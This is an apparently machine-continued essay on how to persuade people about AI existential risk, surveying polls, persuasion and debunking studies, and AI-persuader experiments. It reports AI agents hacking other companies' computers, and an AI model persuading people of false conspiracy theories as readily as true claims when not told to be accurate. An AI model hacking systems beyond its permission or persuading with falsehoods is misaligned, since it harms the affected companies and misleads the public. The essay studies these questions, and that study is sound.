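Some speakers keep the claim and change the values they appeal to, which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer call *moral reframing*. In a 2013 study, they had Americans read about either the harm people do to the environment or the importance of keeping it pure. The purity version came with pictures of filthy drinking water and forests full of rubbish. Conservatives who read it became more supportive of protecting the environment than those who read about harm. In 2015 Feinberg and Willer reported similar results on other subjects, including that conservatives were more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Few people do this unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives, fewer than one in ten appealed to conservative values, and conservatives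 were no better at appealing to liberal ones.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who puts the risk of extinction well above 50%, tried something similar in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He began with extinction, but he had noticed that many people seem oddly unconcerned by it, so he spent most of his talk on what superintelligence would do even if everyone survived. He argued that it would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He also said that AI systems would cross the country's digital borders like immigrants who never assimilate, that they would take everyone's job, and that their makers were building a false god.

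Miller thought the talk went well, judging by the questions and the interest from conservative media. Nobody surveyed the audience, so the talk is a good example of the method but doesn't show that it works. People who dislike Silicon Valley may also applaud an attack on it without changing their minds about extinction.

A critic asked whether Miller really shared his listeners' dislike of atheism and genetic engineering, and thought it manipulative to talk as if he did. Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. He does call himself a conservative and a patriot, so a good deal of the talk was sincere. Moral reframing is honest when the speaker thinks the reason he gives is a good one, even if a different reason persuaded him. A speaker who thinks religion is nonsense manipulates believers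 when he warns them about a false god.

A speech aimed at one audience can also reach others. Miller's is on YouTube, where people who favour immigration may watch it and conclude that worrying about AI is something nationalists do. So a frame that wins over one side could make the subject more partisan. At the moment, the greater risk may be that conservatives come to see concern about AI as liberal, because in YouGov's figures the rise in concern since 2023 is among liberals.

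### When something happens

Listeners also learn from events, whatever campaigners talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the CAIS statement came out in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose with news of three deaths: a Belgian man in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in 2024 and Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings and summits, then climbed in late August 2025 with the reports about Raine.

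This is the best evidence that a familiar harm can get people interested in rules, but searches are a crude measure. The charts show relative interest, not how many people searched or what they wanted. Someone who searches for "AI regulation" could be a lawyer for an AI company. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly that August, which Trippenbach and colleagues dismiss as a by-product of interest in the suicides. If they are right about the cause, the rise is weak evidence that some people went on from the familiar harm to the larger one.

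The hacking incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was closer to what people who fear AI had been warning about. Newcomers can remember such a report and check it without trusting any campaigner. But it should raise their estimate of the risk only to the extent that sceptics hadn't expected such an incident. They could also find it reassuring that nobody died, the company found out, and better security might prevent a repeat. The incident is stronger evidence for the risk of serious accidents than for the risk of extinction.

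### Opinion before and after the incidents

If the incidents had changed public opinion sharply, polls that repeated a question should show a jump after July 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March, well before the break-ins. Quinnipiac University Poll asked the same question again in September. Gallup (2026) has a longer series on a similar question, but its 2026 result was in the news by 29 July, so the interviews probably took place before most people had heard of the hacking. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports a shorter Reuters/Ipsos series.

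| Question to US adults | Earlier answers | Latest answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Birnbaum; Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The Straits Times |

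In Quinnipiac's series, all of the rise came before the incidents. The later two-point fall is within the margin of error. The three-point rise in the last row, from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people, is weak evidence too. If the August poll was about the same size, two such polls would differ by at least three points about one time in nine even if nobody had changed their mind.

Americans had soured on AI earlier, apparently for more ordinary reasons. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. By March, 65% opposed AI data centres in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports worry about jobs in a late-June survey. Semafor's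 *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 in Gallup's survey thought AI did more harm than good.

None of these questions mentions extinction, so fear of extinction could have grown while general opinion stayed the same. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, but there is no earlier figure from the same poll to compare this with. In YouGov's longer series on the end of humanity, conservatives were about as worried in September 2026 (44%) as in 2023. But MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* puts YouGov's figure for all adults in late 2024 at only 36%. Conservatives may well have become less worried after 2023 and then more worried again, as Gallup's respondents did on the broader question. The rise among liberals could also have come at any time in those three years.

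### Why the causes can't be separated

If fear of extinction did rise in 2026, the incidents could explain it, but so could the public warnings that insiders gave in the same months. In September, a researcher quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade above 10%, and heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of those calls. People were also using more capable AI systems at work, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres.

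These causes also produce one another. More capable agents are better at breaking into other companies' computers. Break-ins give insiders a reason to speak up, and their warnings lead journalists to write about the break-ins again. A respondent who became worried in September might not know which of these had made her worried.

Pollsters often ask about a subject when it is in the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, for example, followed a week of warnings. Polls taken at such times measure worry near its height, and only another poll in a quieter month can show how much of it lasts.

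The Reuters/Ipsos series comes closest to separating two of the causes. Its August poll followed OpenAI's disclosure and its September poll followed the new warnings, so a clear rise between them would have suggested that the warnings were the cause, but the rise was too small to tell. An experiment could separate the causes better by randomly assigning people to read about a break-in, an insider's warning, a new model's abilities or something unrelated. Most participants would already have heard the news by now, so it would be best to run the experiment just after the next incident, before the commentary begins.

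## Conversation, counterarguments and answers fitted to the listener

An essay writer has to guess what readers doubt about AI risk, and can easily guess wrong. Among Americans who told Rethink Priorities why they disagreed with the CAIS statement, few said that people would keep AI under control, so ten pages on loss of control may not address what most of them doubt.

In a conversation, listeners can ask about their own objections, which a lecture may not address. Suppose Maria, who runs the computers at a hospital, thinks people can just switch a dangerous AI system off. A lecturer spends ten minutes explaining why a capable system might resist being switched off. Maria follows all of it but remains unconvinced. She could already imagine a machine resisting, but she thinks resistance is useless when somebody is standing next to the power switch.

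A speaker could start by asking Maria who would switch the system off, and when. She says the staff would do it as soon as they saw something strange. He mentions the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies before anyone stopped them. She points out that somebody did stop them. He agrees, and asks how fast her hospital could switch off its patient records system if it malfunctioned. She says it would take a meeting, because the wards depend on it, though they do have paper forms for emergencies. She still expects people to switch a dangerous system off, but she is less sure they would do it in time. He has learned about the paper forms, which are a fair point against his argument.

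The conversation brought out Maria's actual reason, which the lecture missed, but asking her to explain her view could also make her more attached to it. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people, found that corrections of false information work less well when people have first come up with reasons to believe it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known test of answers fitted to the listener comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in her own words, gave the evidence that had convinced her, and rated her confidence that the theory was true from 0 to 100. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo read this account and tried to talk her out of the theory over three rounds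 of messages, which took about eight minutes. A randomly chosen control group chatted with the model about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs.

Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. As a share of the scale, this is two or three times the effect of Scott Alexander's essays, though people who start near 80 out of 100 also have a lot of room to drop. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Costello and colleagues questioned the participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change. Even if everyone who didn't answer had returned to their old opinion, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

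Belief in the theory fell by about 6 points even among people who called it extremely important to their view of the world. This is some evidence against the idea that people hold such beliefs mainly because they need them. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Roughly 25 participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall significantly, and this change differed significantly from the change for the other theories. That is what one would hope for, but the sample is small.

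These participants had specific evidence that the model could rebut, but many people who doubt existential risk from AI only have a sense that it sounds far-fetched. Someone could also use the same method to talk people out of worrying about AI.

### Which ingredient did the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments, with 2,193 people in total, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

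| Experiment | What participants got | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | The usual conversation | 10.9 |
| First | A warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | An AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | An AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
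| Second | The usual conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One message written for the participant | 11.8 |
| Second | A conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts did clearly worse than the usual conversation. In that version, the AI still called the theory false but used analogies and appeals to feelings, such as asking people who thought 9/11 was an inside job to consider the victims. The AI told to inform was much less chatty and friendly than usual, but belief fell as far as it did in the usual conversation. When Costello and colleagues asked people what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts and logic.

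The first experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 6 points, which is more than half the effect of the usual conversation, so friendliness could matter somewhat. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and precise detail, so it is unclear which of the three matters most.

In the second experiment, a single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect (range 58% to 101%), which suggests that back-and-forth conversation isn't essential. But that message still answered the participant's own reasons. Every version was tailored in this way, so the experiments can't show how much the tailoring contributes.

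In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. With one model, conversations changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word written message did, and with another, 52% more. Tailoring the arguments by giving the model information about the person beforehand, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added less than half a percentage point to the opinion change on average.

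The small gain shows that giving a model this information in advance adds little, but not that tailoring does, since a model without it could still read the objections people typed and answer them. The conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so they had room for many more facts. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The evidence that relevant facts persuade people is therefore stronger than the evidence that finding the exact objection does. Maria's conversation may have worked better than the lecture because it gave her facts relevant to her doubt, and a well-informed essay for hospital managers might have done nearly as well.

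Humans could use the same method if they knew enough. In a study by Esther Boissin and colleagues, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI. But few campaign volunteers could answer whatever a stranger says about data centres, China or the history of failed predictions. Existing conversations about AI risk don't show how well people use the method, because neither Gates's interviews nor the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a control group.

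### Deep canvassing

Campaigners also use *deep canvassing*, which relies much less on facts. A volunteer knocks on a voter's door, asks about her experiences, listens without judging and tells a story in return. The journal *Science* published an early study of the method by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, then retracted it in May 2015. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, LaCour denied the accusations against him but said the original data no longer existed.

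David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped to expose the problems, then ran a real experiment with 56 canvassers and 501 voters in South Florida. *Durably reducing transphobia* describes how the canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes and encouraged them to see things from another person's perspective, while a control group talked about recycling. Prejudice against transgender people fell, and the difference was still there three months later. Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes* reports that this change was larger than the change in Americans' attitudes to gay and lesbian people between 1998 and 2012.

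Later experiments found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, on attitudes to transgender people and to immigrants without legal status. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect, but those that added an exchange of stories changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

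Stories worked in door-to-door canvassing where arguments failed, while facts worked on conspiracy theories where stories and appeals to feeling did little. These results may be compatible because the canvassers were trying to change how warmly people felt about immigrants, whereas the conspiracy experiments concerned questions of fact, such as whether the moon landing happened. The probability that AI causes extinction is also a question of fact, so the conspiracy experiments are probably the better guide to changing someone's estimate of that probability. Deep canvassing might do more for listeners who accept the danger but don't care much about it, though nobody seems to have tried this.

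Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, distinguished between several kinds of story and found support for *perspective-getting*, which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. It isn't obvious what the equivalent story would be for human extinction, since nobody would survive to describe it. An engineer could describe why she left an AI company, but her story would be evidence about her fears more than about AI.

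AI models seem to be poor at deep canvassing. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded people less when told to use it than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. We can infer little about human canvassers from this, since a model has no experiences of its own to exchange.

### Raising objections and answering them

Someone writing an article or addressing a hall can't hold a conversation with her audience, but she can still raise their likely objections herself. Psychologists call this a *two-sided message*. The message is *refutational* if she answers the objections and *nonrefutational* if she only mentions them.

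In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, of messages that raise objections to their own argument, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Messages that answered the objections persuaded people more than one-sided messages did. Outside advertising, messages that left the objections unanswered persuaded people less than one-sided messages. An earlier experiment, *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same order for the three types across 17 messages.

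The AI Impacts poll fits this pattern, since estimates of the risk tended to fall when readers saw counterarguments without replies. When a speaker answers an objection, listeners learn that her case can withstand it and that she knows what her critics think.

Answering objections early may also help later. In the 1960s, William McGuire found that people who had read a mild attack on one of their beliefs and a reply to it resisted a stronger attack better than people who had read only arguments for the belief. He compared this to vaccination. If a newcomer first hears the objection that people can switch AI off from a critic, she may feel that the advocate hid it from her.

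*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, such as whether to mention opposing arguments and whether to use a story or plain text. The average differences in persuasiveness were real but small, and a speaker couldn't count on any of them in a particular case.

The research also gives speakers a reason to raise only the objections they can rebut. Some objections to AI risk have no good answer yet, such as the objection that nobody knows whether systems much more capable than today's will have stable aims. Omitting these might persuade a few more people, but it would leave listeners thinking they had heard the other side when they had heard only its weakest points. They would be worse informed than listeners who know they haven't heard the other side.

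### AI systems as persuaders

If facts account for most of persuasion, a machine that can produce them instantly has a large advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI model for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who had chosen the topics with the other debaters and could win up to £1,000.

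| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with control (points) | How much more the AI achieved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. An ordinary AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

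They also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In contrast, people who had come to doubt a conspiracy theory still doubted it just as much after two months. The longer delay may explain part of the difference. Another reason may be that people keep hearing arguments about public policy, whereas few hear new arguments that the moon landing was fake. AI risk is now often in the news, so changes of opinion about it may fade as changes in political opinion do.

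None of the proposals was about extinction from AI. The participants had also agreed to take a paid survey, whereas someone who meets an AI advocate on a website can close the page after the first paragraph.

### A chatbot that argues for AI risk

No one appears to have published a controlled test of a chatbot that argues that AI poses an existential risk. An advocacy group that runs such a chatbot says on its fundraising page, AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, that users moved on average "nearly halfway" towards completely changing their minds.

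The figure comes from users who rated the conversation from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The group didn't ask for users' opinions beforehand or use a control group. The question was how *helpful* the conversation had been, so a user who found it clear and learned something might choose 5 without becoming any more worried. Users who became less worried couldn't show that on the scale, and one person gave a 0 because he was already convinced. People who clicked on an advertisement about AI risk and stayed to rate the answer were also unlikely to be typical newcomers, and nobody independent has checked the numbers.

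The group also says that its side wins when both sides present their arguments. It could test this claim by giving some users a chatbot that argues just as hard for the other side.

### Which methods favour true claims

If a chatbot convinces people equally often whether its claim is true or false, being convinced by it is no evidence that the claim is true. A method of persuasion is better judged by how much more it persuades people of true claims than of false ones.

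Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
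|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the model wasn't instructed to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, and participants rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory. With the instruction, arguing against the theory worked more than twice as well as arguing for it. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead.

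Listeners can't apply this filter themselves. In the British debates, people's suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (0.05), and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. So a fast stream of facts is a reason for caution unless somebody else checks them. Even then, a speaker can mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out context, which is presumably how the model still raised belief by 4.6 points.

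Warnings don't solve the problem either. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. A warning that makes people harder to persuade of anything also makes them less likely to accept true claims.

Letting someone reply works better, because it affects true and false claims differently. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had it correct its false claims. Belief in the theory fell below its starting level. When they added corrections after conversations against a theory, the effect of those conversations survived. Akbir Khan and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when human judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read while two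 AI models argued for different answers and could quote the text. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Training the models to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because both sides were persuasive and the quotations were genuine.

All these tests relied on somebody knowing the answer. GPT-4o could follow an instruction to be accurate about the moon landing because its training data contained the facts. No fact-checker can say whether AI will cause human extinction, so two chatbots could argue for a 90% risk and a 1% risk using only accurate facts, and both could persuade people. Whoever builds the chatbot chooses which case it makes, and both AI companies and advocacy groups have a stake in the answer. Fact-checking does help with smaller claims, such as what happened in a particular test or what a company admitted, and a listener can discard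 an argument that depends on a false one.

Human speakers seem to lose little persuasiveness by being fair. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) considers whether speakers gain by being evasive, for example by leaving their conclusion unstated. O'Keefe's reviews found that stating the conclusion openly is slightly more persuasive, and so is answering objections. The speaker who talked with Maria could also send her the best article he knows by someone who disagrees with him. If she reads it and is still worried a week later, her worry is better evidence than anything she felt during the conversation.
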